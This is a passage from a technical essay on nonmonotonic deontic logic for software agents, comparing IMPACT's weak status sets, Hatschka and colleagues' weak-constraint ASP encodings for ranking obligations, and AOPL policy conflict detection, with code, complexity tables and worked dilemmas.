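The rule again yields a duty to commit arson, even though it never combines two incompatible duties. It mistakenly treats p ∨ q as a separate duty, when p ∨ q came only from "be at lunch", which ¬p had already overridden. Van Fraassen wondered whether he needed a language that could refer to the imperatives themselves. Maximal consistent sets are built from those imperatives. Here the sets are {p} and {¬p}, and neither implies q. IMPACT avoids the paradox differently. An agent has an obligation only if a rule produces it, and no rule leads from O p to O(p ∨ q).

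The account also keeps the harmless inferences that simpler conflict-tolerant logics lose. If the agent has a further duty to visit Tom, and a duty to hand him a letter if it visits, there are still two maximal consistent sets, one with lunch and one without. Both contain the duties about Tom, so both imply that the agent hands over the letter.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Horty's later book, *Reasons as Defaults*, contrasts two ways to decide what an agent ought to do when the maximal sets disagree. Under the first, the agent ought to do something if at least one maximal set supports it. Under the second, every maximal set must support it. In the drowning case, the rescuer can save either person but not both, so there is one maximal set for each. Under the first approach, the rescuer ought to save the one and ought to save the other, but has no duty to save both. Under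 the second, the rescuer's only duty is to save one or the other.

The "all" approach never gives the rescuer incompatible duties, but it also does not record the conflict. A rescuer who saves one person has done everything required, and someone who misses lunch to go to the hospital has no unmet duty that would call for an apology. The "some" approach keeps both duties but does not determine which one the agent should fulfil. IMPACT's weak status sets combine the two approaches fairly well for the requests. Both obligations appear in every weak status set, but the agent takes its actions from just one set. If it took only the actions common to all the sets, it would again serve nobody.

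*Moral dilemmas and nonmonotonic logic* introduces a special logic for duties. *Two approaches to the formalisation of defeasible deontic reasoning* (1997) instead recommends adding the standard deontic principles to an existing default logic. These principles include axiom D, which prevents O p and O ¬p from holding in the same set of conclusions. Conflicting duties therefore end up in separate sets, each of which omits the duty that gives way. A reviewer of the paper found it odd to keep axiom D in a system meant for analysing moral dilemmas. Keeping it is a drawback for an agent that has to make amends, because the conclusions no longer contain the duty the agent broke.

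### Finding a weak status set

For programs without negation or integrity constraints, a simple greedy method finds a weak rational status set:

1. Start with A empty and compute the status set. If it is already inconsistent, stop, because there is no weak rational status set.
2. Choose an obligation that the agent has not met, add its action to A and recompute.
3. If the result is consistent, keep the action in A. Otherwise set it aside for good.
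4. Repeat until there are no unmet obligations left to try.

With three requests, the outcome depends on the order in which the agent tries them. If it tries r1 first, it ends up with {r1}, because r2 and r3 both fail afterwards. If it tries r2 or r3 first, it ends up with {r2, r3}. If the order is random, it serves only r1 a third of the time.

The method takes polynomial time because the agent never has to reconsider an action it has set aside. Enlarging A only adds statements to the status set, and adding statements can't make an inconsistent set consistent. This argument fails when there are integrity constraints. For example, the database that lists John Smith's pay as 46,000 allows only one entry per person and company. Suppose the agent has one obligation to add an entry of 30,000 and another to delete the old entry. If it tries the addition first, the database would have two entries,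 so the agent sets the addition aside. It then tries the deletion, which works, and ends up with no entry, even though it could have met both obligations.

Eiter and colleagues worked out how hard the main questions become in each case. The table uses standard complexity classes. Problems in P have a polynomial-time method. For problems in NP, someone who is given a solution can check it in polynomial time, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Co-NP is the counterpart for showing that there is no solution. Σ2P contains the problems that would be in NP if a helper answered NP questions instantly, and Σ3P is one level higher. Π2P and Π3P are their counterparts for "no" answers. For every entry other than P, the question is among the hardest in its class.

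| Question | No negation, no integrity constraints | No negation, integrity constraints | Negation, no integrity constraints | Negation and integrity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a weak rational status set? | P | NP | NP | Σ2P |
| Is a given status set weak rational? | P | co-NP | co-NP | Π2P |
| Does the agent do a in some of them? | NP | NP | Σ2P | Σ3P |
| Does the agent do a in all of them? | co-NP | Π2P | Π2P | Π3P |

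For ordinary rational status sets, all four questions are in P when the program has no negation, with or without integrity constraints, so tolerating violations requires more computation. Weak reasonable status sets require less computation in the hardest case, because for programs with negation their complexity is that of the third column even with integrity constraints. All these results assume a fixed program and measure how the computation grows with the agent's data. If the program can grow too, the complexity is typically exponentially higher.

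The bottom two rows correspond to the philosophers' "some" and "all", and they are hard even for the simplest programs because there can be so many maximal sets. Thirty separate pairs of conflicting requests produce 2^30 weak status sets, more than a billion. Eiter and colleagues use this in their proof by giving the agent two obligations for each variable in a logical formula, one to set it to true and another to set it to false, with an action constraint that prevents doing both. Each weak rational status set then corresponds to one way of assigning truth values to the variables. A further rule makes the agent perform an extra action whenever the formula is false. The agent therefore performs that action in every set exactly when the formula can never be true, and checking whether a formula can never be true is a standard co-NP-complete problem.

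To act, an agent needs only one weak status set, which the greedy method finds quickly. It is harder to determine in advance what the agent might do, as an auditor must when checking that it will never take a certain action.

For programs with negation but no integrity constraints, even finding one weak rational status set is hard. Eiter and colleagues place the task in the class FNP//log, which roughly means that the agent could guess a solution and check it in polynomial time if it already knew the size of the largest workable A. Their method computes this size, finds a set A of that size and then looks for the smallest status set that goes with it. The result is valid because a largest set is always inclusion-maximal. But in the three-request case the method never returns {r1}, because {r2, r3} is larger. The choice of algorithm can therefore decide which clients the agent serves, even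 though the definition treats both sets alike.

*Heterogeneous Active Agents, III*, a follow-up on IMPACT, identifies a class of agent programs, called weak regular agent programs, that can run in polynomial time. "Weak" here is unrelated to weak status sets.

### Conflicts that remain

Some conflicts leave the agent without even a weak status set. The simplest example is an action that is both obligatory and forbidden:

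```
O(a).
F(a).
```

Changing A only changes which obligations lead to actions. "O implies P" still holds for every action, so O(a) produces P(a), which clashes with F(a) whether or not the agent does a. An obligation and a waiver for the same action clash in the same way. The method also doesn't help if the program contains Do(serve(r1)) and Do(serve(r2)) as facts, because the agent can only drop obligations.

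The program for suing Jim Black has no weak reasonable status set either, because the lawsuit still ends up both obligatory and forbidden.

Eiter and colleagues think that if an agent can't avoid a conflict even by violating obligations, there is a major problem, and one should ask whether the designer has stated the program properly. That is reasonable for the two facts above, but less so for norms that conflict only in particular circumstances. For example, when a defence lawyer's client commits perjury, one rule may oblige the lawyer to disclose it while another forbids disclosing anything confidential. There is then no weak status set, so an agent with these rules would stop all its work, including work for other clients.

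A designer can avoid this by writing the prohibition as an obligation to keep the secret, with an action constraint that prevents the agent from both keeping and disclosing it. The case then has the same form as the two requests, and the agent has two weak status sets. The two versions would be equivalent in standard deontic logic, where F p means the same as O ¬p, but in IMPACT the choice between them determines whether the agent can act at all. Some later logics make this rewriting unnecessary by allowing O p and F p to hold together.

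Even when weak status sets exist, they may include bad choices. If an agent is obliged to go to lunch and to take the child to hospital, but can't do both, either is a weak rational option, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the hospital. Eiter and colleagues note that if all actions had a fixed order, a program without negation or integrity constraints would have at most one weak rational status set, which the greedy method finds by always trying the earliest remaining action. Putting the hospital before lunch makes the agent go to the hospital, but this requires the designer to rank the obligations.

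## How can some obligations be ranked above others?

IMPACT gives a designer three ways to choose among status sets, but none of them ranks the obligations themselves. Two of them compare what the sets forbid or permit. A rational status set is F-preferred if no other rational status set forbids a strict subset of the actions it forbids. It is P-preferred if no other permits a strict subset of the actions it permits. For example, the rule "do a if a is not forbidden" has the rational status sets {Do(a), P(a)} and {F(a)}. The first is F-preferred because it forbids nothing, and the second is P-preferred because it permits nothing. Eiter and colleagues call these attitudes brave and cautious, respectively. Both definitions compare sets by inclusion, not size, so a set that forbids b and c and another that forbids only a can both be F-preferred.

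Neither definition would help the agent that can serve only one of two clients, because both of its weak status sets permit serving either client and forbid nothing, so they rank equally.

The third way is a cost function, which assigns a number to each combination of a current state and a set of actions. Eiter and colleagues intend it for cases like a factory that chooses between two suppliers by weighing price, transport and delivery date. A designer could also use one to give going to the hospital a lower cost than going to lunch, but the numbers would then belong to sets of actions, not to duties. A fixed penalty for each broken obligation is not a valid cost function, because it ignores the state and yet falls when the agent does more. Eiter and colleagues also suggest that all weak status sets could be put in a total order, but they don't explain how to get such an order from a ranking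 of duties.

Hatschka and colleagues, including Thomas Eiter, who also co-authored IMPACT, criticise it for satisfying a maximal subset of obligations "without considering possible preferences among them". In the master's thesis behind this criticism, *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints* (2022), Hatschka makes the stronger claim that IMPACT cannot make an agent put a child's emergency before a dinner. This is too strong, since a suitable cost function can do it, but the designer would have to work out the right costs by hand. Hatschka and colleagues offer a more direct method.

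### A core that guesses obligations

In IMPACT, rules derive the obligations and the agent then meets as many as it can. Hatschka and colleagues have the solver guess which actions are obligatory, and weak constraints penalise it for leaving out an obligation that the norms call for. All their programs share a core of eleven rules. They wrote it for the solver DLV. In the standard ASP notation, with a comment after each `%` sign, the rules are:

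```
O(X) | -O(X) :- act(X).        % 1: guess whether it is a duty
F(X) | -F(X) :- act(X).        % 2: guess whether it is forbidden
:- O(X), -Dia(X).              % 3: every duty must be an option
-Dia(X) :- -Do(X), act(X).     % 4: what the agent leaves undone is no option
:- O(X), F(X).                 % 5: no duty to do something forbidden
Do(X) | -Do(X) :- act(X).      % 6: guess whether the agent does it
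:- F(X), Do(X).                % 7: the agent does nothing forbidden
Happens(X) :- Do(X).           % 8: every action is also an event
:- Do(X), -Dia(X).             % 9: the agent does nothing impossible
:~ O(X). [1@1, o, X]           % 10: small penalty for each duty
:~ F(X). [1@1, f, X]           % 11: small penalty for each prohibition
```

The sign `|` means "or". The designer lists the relevant actions with `act`, and the solver makes the three guesses separately for each one.

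`Dia` is short for "diamond", the symbol for possibility in modal logic. `-Dia(X)` means that X is not an option, either because it is impossible or because the agent has decided against it. Rules 3 and 4 therefore rule out any obligation that the agent doesn't carry out, because if the agent does not do X, X is not an option and can't be obligatory. Rule 5 is axiom D. Rule 8 lets actions and outside events affect norms in the same way.

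Rules 10 and 11 keep the solver from inventing obligations and prohibitions. A norm has to outweigh this penalty, which is why norms start at level 2. Here is the norm "a is obligatory":

```
:~ -O(a). [1@2, a]
```

For a single action, rules 1 to 9 allow exactly four combinations:

| Guess | Penalty at level 2 | Penalty at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a is obligatory, and the agent does it | 0 | 1 |
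| a is forbidden, and the agent doesn't do it | 1 | 1 |
| a is neither, and the agent does it | 1 | 0 |
| a is neither, and the agent doesn't do it | 1 | 0 |

With the norm, only the combination in the top row is optimal. Without it, level 2 has no penalties, so the bottom two rows tie and the agent may choose freely.

This freedom goes further than in IMPACT, where a rational status set contains an action only if the rules require it. In one of Hatschka's test cases, Jones must help Smith because someone is mugging Smith. If the program lists mugging as one of Jones's possible actions and has no norm against it, in one optimal model Jones both helps Smith and mugs him. A designer therefore has to write down even obvious prohibitions. The optimal models are meant as equally acceptable options, from which another component, such as a trained game-playing agent, picks one.

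### Six kinds of obligation

Hatschka and colleagues distinguish six kinds of obligation and give a pattern for each. In the table, w is the weight and l is the level. Most of the examples come from a set of driving rules in Hatschka's thesis.

| Kind | Example | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | help your neighbours | `:~ -O(a). [w@l, a]` |
| Conditional | stop if the light is red | `:~ -O(a), condition. [w@l, a]` |
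| Disjunction | fit winter or all-season tyres | `:~ -O(a), -O(b). [w@l, ab]` |
| Conjunction | carry your licence and registration | `:~ not conj. [w@l, ab]` with `conj :- O(a), O(b).` |
| With an exception | carry them unless you have proof of theft | `:~ -O(a), not exception. [w@l, a]` |
| Contrary-to-duty | if you don't help, apologise | `:~ -Do(a), -O(b). [w@l, b]` |

A prohibition uses F instead of O, so "cause no damage" becomes `:~ -F(damage). [1@2, damage]`. A constraint can also combine patterns. The duty about tyres applies only in winter, so its constraint contains both the condition `winter` and the two alternatives.

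For a disjunction, the solver returns one optimal model in which winter tyres are obligatory and another in which all-season tyres are. Neither duty holds in both models, so the driver can choose between them.

The conjunction pattern is for duties that are worthless unless every part is done. In the driving example, having only one of the two documents is as bad as having neither, because the police have the same paperwork either way. Without the helper statement `conj`, the designer would need a separate constraint for every possible combination of unfulfilled parts, which is 2^n − 1 constraints for a duty with n parts, or 1,023 for a duty with ten.

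### Plato's dilemma

In Hatschka and colleagues' version of Plato's dilemma, the agent has promised its friend a dinner instead of a lunch. The designer adds these lines to the core:

```
:~ -O(help), Happens(emergency). [1@3, help]
:~ -O(meet). [1@2, meet]
act(help).
act(meet).
:- Do(help), Do(meet).
Happens(emergency).
```

Helping the child is a conditional obligation at level 3, while dinner is a regular obligation at level 2. The integrity constraint says that the agent can't do both. Leaving aside models with needless prohibitions, which only add penalties, there are three cases to compare:

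| Obligatory | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| help | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| meet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The solver compares level 3 first, so in the only optimal model the agent takes the child to hospital. If we delete the fact `Happens(emergency).`, the norm about helping no longer has any effect and the agent goes to dinner.

The method also works when two duties directly contradict each other. In Sartre's dilemma, as Hatschka presents it, someone is obliged to meet Mary and equally obliged not to meet her. The norms are written as `:~ -O(m). [1@2, o]` and `:~ -F(m). [1@2, f]`. Breaking either carries the same penalty, so the solver returns two optimal models, one in which the meeting is obligatory and one in which it is forbidden. In IMPACT, by contrast, an action that is both obligatory and forbidden leaves the agent without even a weak status set. With weak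 constraints, a lawyer's duties to disclose a client's perjury and to keep the client's secrets would no longer halt the whole agent, and the designer could decide which duty wins by putting them on different levels.

### Turning preferences into levels

With only two duties, the designer can choose the levels by hand. For larger sets of norms, Hatschka and colleagues recommend five steps:

1. Decide which of the six kinds each norm belongs to.
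2. Find out which actions the agent can't combine.
3. Write the norms as weak constraints, with levels and weights that reflect their importance.
4. Add an integrity constraint for each impossible combination.
5. Add any other facts the solver needs, such as that running involves moving.

To assign the levels in step 3, the designer only has to say which obligation matters more in each conflict. The designer draws an arrow from each obligation to every obligation it outranks. Obligations with no outgoing arrows go on level 2. The designer then removes them from the drawing, puts those that now have no outgoing arrows on level 3, and continues until none are left. This fails if the arrows form a circle, because each obligation in the circle always keeps an outgoing arrow. Obligations of equal importance can share a single point in the drawing.

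The driving rules show how this works. Hatschka lists eight duties and five preferences among them:

| Duty | Outranks | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Make way for an ambulance | stopping at a red light; giving first aid | 4 |
| Stop at a red light | not holding up traffic | 3 |
| Give first aid | not holding up traffic; reporting damage | 3 |
| Don't hold up traffic | – | 2 |
| Drive to the police to report damage | – | 2 |
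| Cause no damage | – | 2 |
| Carry your documents | – | 2 |
| Have suitable tyres in winter | – | 2 |

Hatschka ran the program on three situations. In one, the driver comes across a medical emergency while an ambulance is approaching. The solver makes it obligatory to move out of the way rather than stop and give first aid, because the ambulance crew has better training and equipment.

### Levels or weights?

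A duty on a higher level overrides any number of duties below it. This seems right when a child's emergency conflicts with a dinner, or even ten dinners. In other cases, several small duties together may matter as much as a large one, so Hatschka and colleagues put them all on the same level and give them weights.

Take again the agent with three requests, which can serve either r1 alone or both r2 and r3. The penalties depend on the ranking:

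| Ranking | Penalty if it serves r1 | Penalty if it serves r2 and r3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on level 2, weight 1 each | 2 | 1 | r2 and r3 |
| r1 on level 3, the others on level 2 | 0 at level 3 | 1 at level 3 | r1 |
| All on level 2, weights 4, 2 and 1 | 3 | 4 | r1 |
| All on level 2, weights 2, 2 and 1 | 3 | 2 | r2 and r3 |
| All on level 2, weights 3, 2 and 1 | 3 | 3 | tie at level 2 |

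Setting weights therefore takes more care than setting levels. In the last two rows, r1 has at least as much weight as either of the others, but that does not guarantee that it prevails.

Hatschka gives three duties that conflict in this way the weights 3, 2 and 1, and reports that both outcomes are optimal. This overlooks rule 10 of the core, which adds a penalty of 1 at level 1 for every obligation in the model. Serving r1 involves one obligation and serving r2 and r3 involves two, so the solver breaks the tie in favour of r1. For a duty exactly as important as three smaller ones together, Hatschka and colleagues recommend a weight of 3k for the large duty and k for each small one, but rule 10 makes the large duty always win there too. To get a tie, the designer has to change rule 10, for instance so that it ignores actions that some norm requires.

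### Optimal sets and maximal sets

Ranking the duties does not take the agent outside the inclusion-maximal sets, as long as the obligations are fixed and every weight is positive. To prove this, we need the exact definition of an optimal model, which Hahn, Thevapalan and colleagues, in *Knowledge Engineering and Reasoning with Answer Set Programs and Conditional Belief Bases* (2026), set out. Let cost_p(M) be the total weight of the constraints that model M violates at level p. Then M is better than N if

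cost_p(M) < cost_p(N) for some level p, and cost_q(M) = cost_q(N) for every level q > p.

A model is optimal if no other model is better.

If a model N is optimal, no other model meets all the obligations that N meets and at least one more. Suppose some model M did, and let p be the highest level of any obligation that M meets and N doesn't. Above p, both models meet the same obligations, so their penalties are equal. At p, M avoids at least one positive penalty that N incurs, and it incurs no penalty that N avoids. M is therefore better than N, which contradicts N being optimal. The core's penalties make no difference, because they are all at level 1, below every norm.

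The converse is false. With three requests of equal weight, {r1} is inclusion-maximal but has a penalty of 2, while {r2, r3} has a penalty of 1. Still, a designer can make any inclusion-maximal set optimal by putting its members on level 3 and all other obligations on level 2. Then only a model that meets every obligation in the set has no penalty at level 3, and since the set is maximal, such a model can't meet any others. For fixed obligations, a ranking therefore selects from the options that IMPACT's weak status sets leave open, and each of those options can be selected by some ranking.

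When meeting one obligation creates another, the same proof shows that the set of violated constraints is minimal under set inclusion. The result can still be surprising, as with the tax agent that can't audit Smith and notify him in the same step. If both norms have weight 1 at level 2, auditing without notice and not auditing at all each break one norm. Rule 10 then favours not auditing, because that model contains no obligations. If the audit matters more, the designer has to put the obligation to audit on a higher level.

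### Duties that nobody has ranked

Levels make every obligation comparable with every other, even those the designer hasn't compared. Suppose the designer ranks O1 above O2 and doesn't rank O3. The procedure puts O2 and O3 on level 2 and O1 on level 3, so O1 also outranks O3.

An unrelated preference can change how O1 and O3 are ranked, even when the designer has stated no preference between them. If the designer adds that O3 outranks another duty, O4, then O3 moves up to level 3 and ties with O1. If O4 in turn outranks O5, then O3 moves up to level 4 and ends up above O1.

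This affects the driving rules. Hatschka leaves a duty on the lowest level if it can't conflict with another, which is why "cause no damage" is there. But suppose we add a case to the program where the agent can only make room for an ambulance by scraping a parked car. The agent scrapes the car, since making way is on level 4 and avoiding damage is on level 2. That may well be the right decision, but nobody decided that making way matters more than avoiding damage. Based on these preferences alone, the norms don't settle the case.

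In Hatschka and colleagues' approach, all obligations are comparable. This caused no trouble in their examples, but they accept that some sets of norms may require solutions that are "inherently incomparable". For such cases they suggest asprin, an extension of the ASP solver clasp that lets users define their own preferences between models.

An existing asprin tool would narrow the gap between the two proposals. *Paraconsistency and Word Puzzles* (2016), which deals with contradictory information rather than duties, uses asprin to compare models group by group in order of importance, and by inclusion within each group. We could put the child's emergency in the top group and the three requests in the group below. The emergency would then always come first, but {r1} and {r2, r3} would both remain acceptable, as in IMPACT, because neither contains the other.

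An unranked duty would still have to go into some group. To keep O3 out of the ranking, the designer could use a Pareto comparison, in which one model is better than another only if it is at least as good by every criterion and strictly better by at least one. The ranked pair O1 and O2 would be one criterion, and O3 would be the other. If O1 and O3 conflict, satisfying either one makes a model better by one criterion and worse by the other, so both options remain. O1 still takes priority over O2 when only those two conflict.

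Ranking obligations is likely to require more computation. *Complex Optimization in Answer Set Programming* (2011) explains that preferences among stable models generally combine an NP problem, finding a model, with a co-NP problem, showing that no better one exists. Numerical penalties make this easier because the solver has a single number to minimize at each level. It can check whether there is a model with a penalty of at most 500, then 250 or 750, and so on, finding the lowest penalty between 0 and 1,000 in about ten checks. It then fixes that value and moves down a level. For a fixed program built on the core, each of these checks is in NP. Once the solver has found the lowest penalties, one more NP check determines whether the agent does a certain action in some optimal model.

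Inclusion and Pareto comparisons provide no such number. Weak rational status sets are compared by inclusion, and for programs with negation the same question about them is Σ2P-complete or harder. Most theorists believe such problems can't be solved with a reasonable number of NP questions. Ranking obligations numerically therefore gives the agent more guidance and makes it easier to predict what the agent might do. Eiter and colleagues did not give the complexity of their cost-optimal status sets.

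### The duty that loses

The optimal model for Plato's dilemma contains `-O(meet)`, so the agent has no obligation to meet its friend for dinner, rather than an obligation it leaves unfulfilled. This follows from rules 3 and 4, which exclude every obligation that the agent doesn't carry out. In effect, the core brings back the assumption of regimentation, which IMPACT's weak status sets relax. It avoids the usual deadlock only because the solver can drop an obligation in exchange for a penalty.

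Hatschka defends this by appealing to what "obligatory" means. On this view, an action is obligatory only if taking it is the best way to act under all the norms together, and less important duties no longer apply when they conflict with a more important one. O(a) then means that the agent should do a, all norms considered. In IMPACT, O(a) is a requirement on the agent, and it stays in the weak status set even if the agent can't meet it.

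For an agent that only needs to choose its next action, the verdict is enough. But it is not enough for an agent that has to make amends. In IMPACT, a rule can require an apology when O(meet) holds and the agent doesn't meet its friend. In Hatschka and colleagues' answer, there is no O(meet) for such a rule to refer to. Their contrary-to-duty pattern gets around this by reacting to the missed action:

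```
:~ promised, -Do(meet), -O(apologise). [1@2, apologise]
```

This works, but the designer has to repeat every condition of the original duty, here `promised`. Otherwise the agent would apologise to people it never promised to meet.

In another of Hatschka's driving tests, the driver has just damaged another car and comes across a medical emergency. The solver makes first aid obligatory and drops the duty to drive straight to the police. If the program runs again after the first aid, this duty returns, because the damage is still among the facts. The prohibition on causing damage stays in the answer throughout, even though the driver has broken it, but only because the program records the damage as an event, with `Happens(damage)`. If it recorded the damage as the driver's own action, with `Do(damage)`, rule 7 would remove the prohibition.

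### Where could the ranking come from?

Hatschka and colleagues assume that people have already agreed on the priorities. Recent work addresses related problems but does not directly continue theirs. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) uses ASP to reason about penalties when an agent has to break a rule to achieve an important goal, for instance in an emergency. The constraints that Gupta and colleagues proposed in the same year are all strict, so none can be ranked above another.

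Hahn and colleagues calculate weights instead of asking the designer for them. They don't discuss obligations, but their method can be tried on the dinner case. It starts from statements of the form "if A, then plausibly B", where "plausibly" can mean that B is part of a good solution. Each statement gets a weight, and each option's penalty is the total weight of the statements it goes against. The weights must ensure that, for every statement, the lowest penalty among options with A and B is smaller than the lowest penalty among options with A but not B.

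The statement "plausibly, the agent meets its friend" has weight w1, and "if there is an emergency, the agent plausibly helps" has weight w2. As before, the agent can't both meet its friend and help.

- Without an emergency, meeting the friend costs nothing and staying away costs w1. So w1 must be greater than 0.
- In an emergency, helping means missing dinner, which costs w1, while going to dinner costs w2. So w2 must be greater than w1.

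The smallest whole numbers that fit are w1 = 1 and w2 = 2. The emergency comes out ahead although nobody ranked it.

However, this depends on how we word the statements. Suppose we change the first one to "if the agent has promised, it plausibly meets its friend". The agent can now help in an emergency without any penalty if it made no promise. Both weights then only need to be greater than 0, so both can be 1. With these weights, the two options tie when an agent has made a promise and faces an emergency. The emergency ranks higher in the original version because its statement is an exception to a general one, not because a child's health matters more than dinner.

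## When does one rule cancel another?

If a child's emergency takes priority over dinner with a friend, the duty to the friend may stay in force, in which case the agent breaks it and should apologise. Or the rule behind the duty may stop applying, in which case the agent has no duty to break, just as someone who parks on a Sunday in a bay reserved from Monday to Saturday doesn't owe a fine.

In *Cancelling and overshadowing*, van der Torre and Tan (1995) make a similar distinction. Other obligations can cancel an obligation, whereas a violation only overshadows it. IMPACT's weak status sets never cancel an obligation, while Hatschka and colleagues' programs drop the losing obligation and incur a penalty.

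Cancellation is hard to express in classical logic. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) includes an axiom for it, called Obligation Cancellation:

O(α) ∧ O(β) ∧ Pref(α, β) → O(α) ∧ ¬O(β)

The axiom is meant to cancel the obligation β when it conflicts with a preferred obligation α. But its left side already contains O(β), so applying it in classical logic produces a contradiction. Because the formula doesn't mention conflict, it also rules out having two obligations of unequal rank, even if they don't conflict. To cancel an obligation without contradiction, a system has to stop the rule before it derives the obligation, which default negation makes possible.

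### A policy language with exceptions

Gelfond and Lobo (2008), in *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems*, used default negation in this way. Their language AOPL, short for Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, is for agents in a changing environment. A policy determines what the agent may and must do in each state of that environment, using four kinds of statement:

- `permitted(e)`: the agent may do action e.
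- `-permitted(e)`: the agent may not do e.
- `obl(h)`: the agent must do h. Here h is either an action e or its omission `-e`, so `obl(-e)` is a duty not to do e.
- `-obl(h)`: the agent has no duty to do h.

Each statement can have a condition and is either strict or defeasible. A defeasible rule normally holds, but another rule can override it. The designer writes it with a label and the word "normally", and can rank two such rules with a statement like `prefer(d2, d1)`.

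Gelfond and Lobo's example is a military policy. An officer may not command a mission that they authorised, but a colonel may. Both rules are defeasible, and the colonel's takes precedence:

```
d1: normally -permitted(command) if authorised
d2: normally permitted(command) if colonel
prefer(d2, d1)
```

The meaning of a policy comes from its translation into a logic program. A strict statement becomes an ordinary rule. A defeasible statement becomes a rule with two extra conditions, and a preference becomes a rule about exceptions:

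```
-permitted(command) :- authorised, not ab(d1), not permitted(command).
permitted(command)  :- colonel, not ab(d2), not -permitted(command).
ab(d1) :- colonel.
```

`ab(d1)` is short for "d1 is abnormal", which means that d1 doesn't apply. The last condition of each defeasible rule gives strict rules priority. A strict rule derives its head whenever its condition holds, and this blocks any defeasible rule with the opposite head.

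For a colonel who authorised the mission, the result depends on how the designer writes the two rules:

| Version | Stable models | May the colonel command? |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | none | no answer |
| Both defeasible, no preference | one with `permitted(command)`, one with `-permitted(command)` | undecided |
| Both defeasible, `prefer(d2, d1)` | one, with `permitted(command)` | yes |

A policy is consistent if its program has at least one stable model in every state, and categorical if it has exactly one in every state. The middle version is consistent but not categorical. Both standards are strict, because one possible state can make a policy fail even if that state never occurs. Even so, an ambiguous policy typically signals a design flaw, according to *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*.

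Compliance concerns an event, which is a state together with the set of actions that the agent carries out in it. A program entails a statement if the statement is in every stable model. An event is then:

- strongly compliant if the program entails `permitted(e)` for every action e in the set;
- weakly compliant if it doesn't entail `-permitted(e)` for any action e in the set;
- non-compliant if it entails `-permitted(e)` for every action e in the set.

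For obligations, an event is compliant if the set includes every action that the agent must do and none that it must not do.

If the policy is consistent, every strongly compliant event is also weakly compliant. Weak compliance also covers actions that no rule mentions and, on this definition, actions on which the policy is undecided. An officer who only takes command of a forbidden mission is non-compliant, but because of the word "every" in the last definition, one who also does something permitted oddly fits none of the three categories. Later work on planning builds penalties and behaviour modes on these categories.

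### Obligatory but not permitted

*An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) adds to the military policy a rule that an officer must command a mission if a superior orders it. Suppose an officer below the rank of colonel authorised a mission, and a superior orders that officer to command it. The program derives both `obl(command)` and `-permitted(command)`.

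A conflict like this would stop an IMPACT agent, but AOPL doesn't detect it. The solver treats `obl` and `permitted` as unrelated, so the program has one stable model. This state therefore doesn't make the policy inconsistent or ambiguous, even though the officer gets two instructions that nobody could follow together.

The solver also finds no contradiction between `obl(e)` and `obl(-e)`, because the negation of `obl(e)` is `-obl(e)`, even though any course of action violates one of the two duties. AOPL also doesn't treat `-permitted(e)` and `obl(-e)` as equivalent. A designer can add two rules that derive each from the other, but this only gives the officer two opposite duties, which the solver still doesn't treat as an inconsistency.

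An earlier agent architecture by Meyer and Inclezan treated any policy with such a conflict as inconsistent. Inclezan now prefers to show the conflict to the people who wrote the policy and let them decide what to change. Gelfond and Lobo made the first two rules in the colonel example defeasible because the rules contradicted each other. Inclezan is concerned here too, because a programmer who does this is guessing what the policy's author meant and may know less about the subject than the author does.

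Her method reifies the rules, meaning it turns them into data. Each rule gets a label, and facts record its head, its conditions, its type and the English sentence it came from. A general program then works out which rules apply, and derives `holds(permitted(command))` instead of `permitted(command)`. This helps when two strict rules contradict each other. The original translation then has no stable model, so there is nothing to inspect for the cause. In the reified version, `holds(permitted(command))` and `holds(-permitted(command))` can be in the same model, because the solver treats them as two different names. Inclezan states that the stable models of the two translations correspond one to one, but given this difference, that can only be true of consistent policies.

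Finding the officer's conflict then takes one rule:

```
require_cons(E,R1,R2,1) :- holds(R1), head(R1, obl(E)),
                           holds(R2), head(R2, -permitted(E)).
```

The number at the end shows how urgently the author should reconsider the two rules:

| Urgency | Conflict |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent must do e but may not. |
| 2 | The agent may do e but must not. |
| 3 | The agent must do e, and the policy leaves open whether it may. |

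Another rule looks up the English sentences, so whoever wrote the military policy would see the sentence about superiors' orders next to the one about missions an officer authorised. As printed, the rule for urgency 3 has a variable for a second policy rule, but nothing in its body gives that variable a value. ASP solvers reject such rules, so anyone implementing the method has to change it.

Similar rules detect contradictions, ambiguities and gaps. If the policy doesn't settle whether an action is permitted, the program either reports that no rule mentions the action or lists the unmet conditions that keep the existing rules from applying.

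The analysis assumes that rule conditions never mention permissions or obligations, so it can't yet handle a policy in which one duty depends on another.

### A cancelled rule can still cancel others

The reified translation handles all preferences with a single rule, in which `b(R1)` stands for the condition of R1:

```
holds(ab(R2)) :- prefer(R1,R2), holds(b(R1)).
```

This rule checks whether the condition of R1 holds, but not whether R1 itself applies. The difference matters once preferences form a chain. Suppose d1 obliges an agent to take a child to hospital in an emergency, d2 obliges it to attend a lunch it has promised to attend, and d3 obliges it to phone a client who is waiting. The agent can't phone during lunch, but it could phone from the hospital. The designer ranks d1 above d2 and d2 above d3:

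```
obl(hospital) :- emergency, not ab(d1), not -obl(hospital).
obl(lunch)    :- promised,  not ab(d2), not -obl(lunch).
obl(phone)    :- waiting,   not ab(d3), not -obl(phone).
ab(d2) :- emergency.
ab(d3) :- promised.
```

If all three conditions hold, the solver reasons as follows:

1. There is an emergency, so `ab(d2)` holds and the agent has no duty to go to lunch.
2. The agent has promised to go to lunch, so `ab(d3)` holds and it has no duty to phone.
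3. Nothing cancels d1, so the agent must go to the hospital.

A lunch that the agent has no duty to attend therefore does not create a duty to phone the client. The problem is easy to miss in policies like the military one, where each rule contradicts the next. There, d1 and d3 have the same conclusion, so the verdict is the same even if d3 is missing.

A strict rule can lead to a worse result. Suppose the agent has no duty to go to the hospital if an ambulance has already taken the child:

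```
-obl(hospital) :- ambulance.
```

This blocks d1, but the emergency still cancels d2 and the promise still cancels d3. The agent now has no duties, although nothing prevents it from going to lunch.

One possible repair, letting a rule cancel another only if the first rule itself applies, would undo the colonel's exception. The prohibition could then block the colonel's permission, so the permission would not apply and would not cancel the prohibition. This would create a second stable model, in which the colonel may not command.

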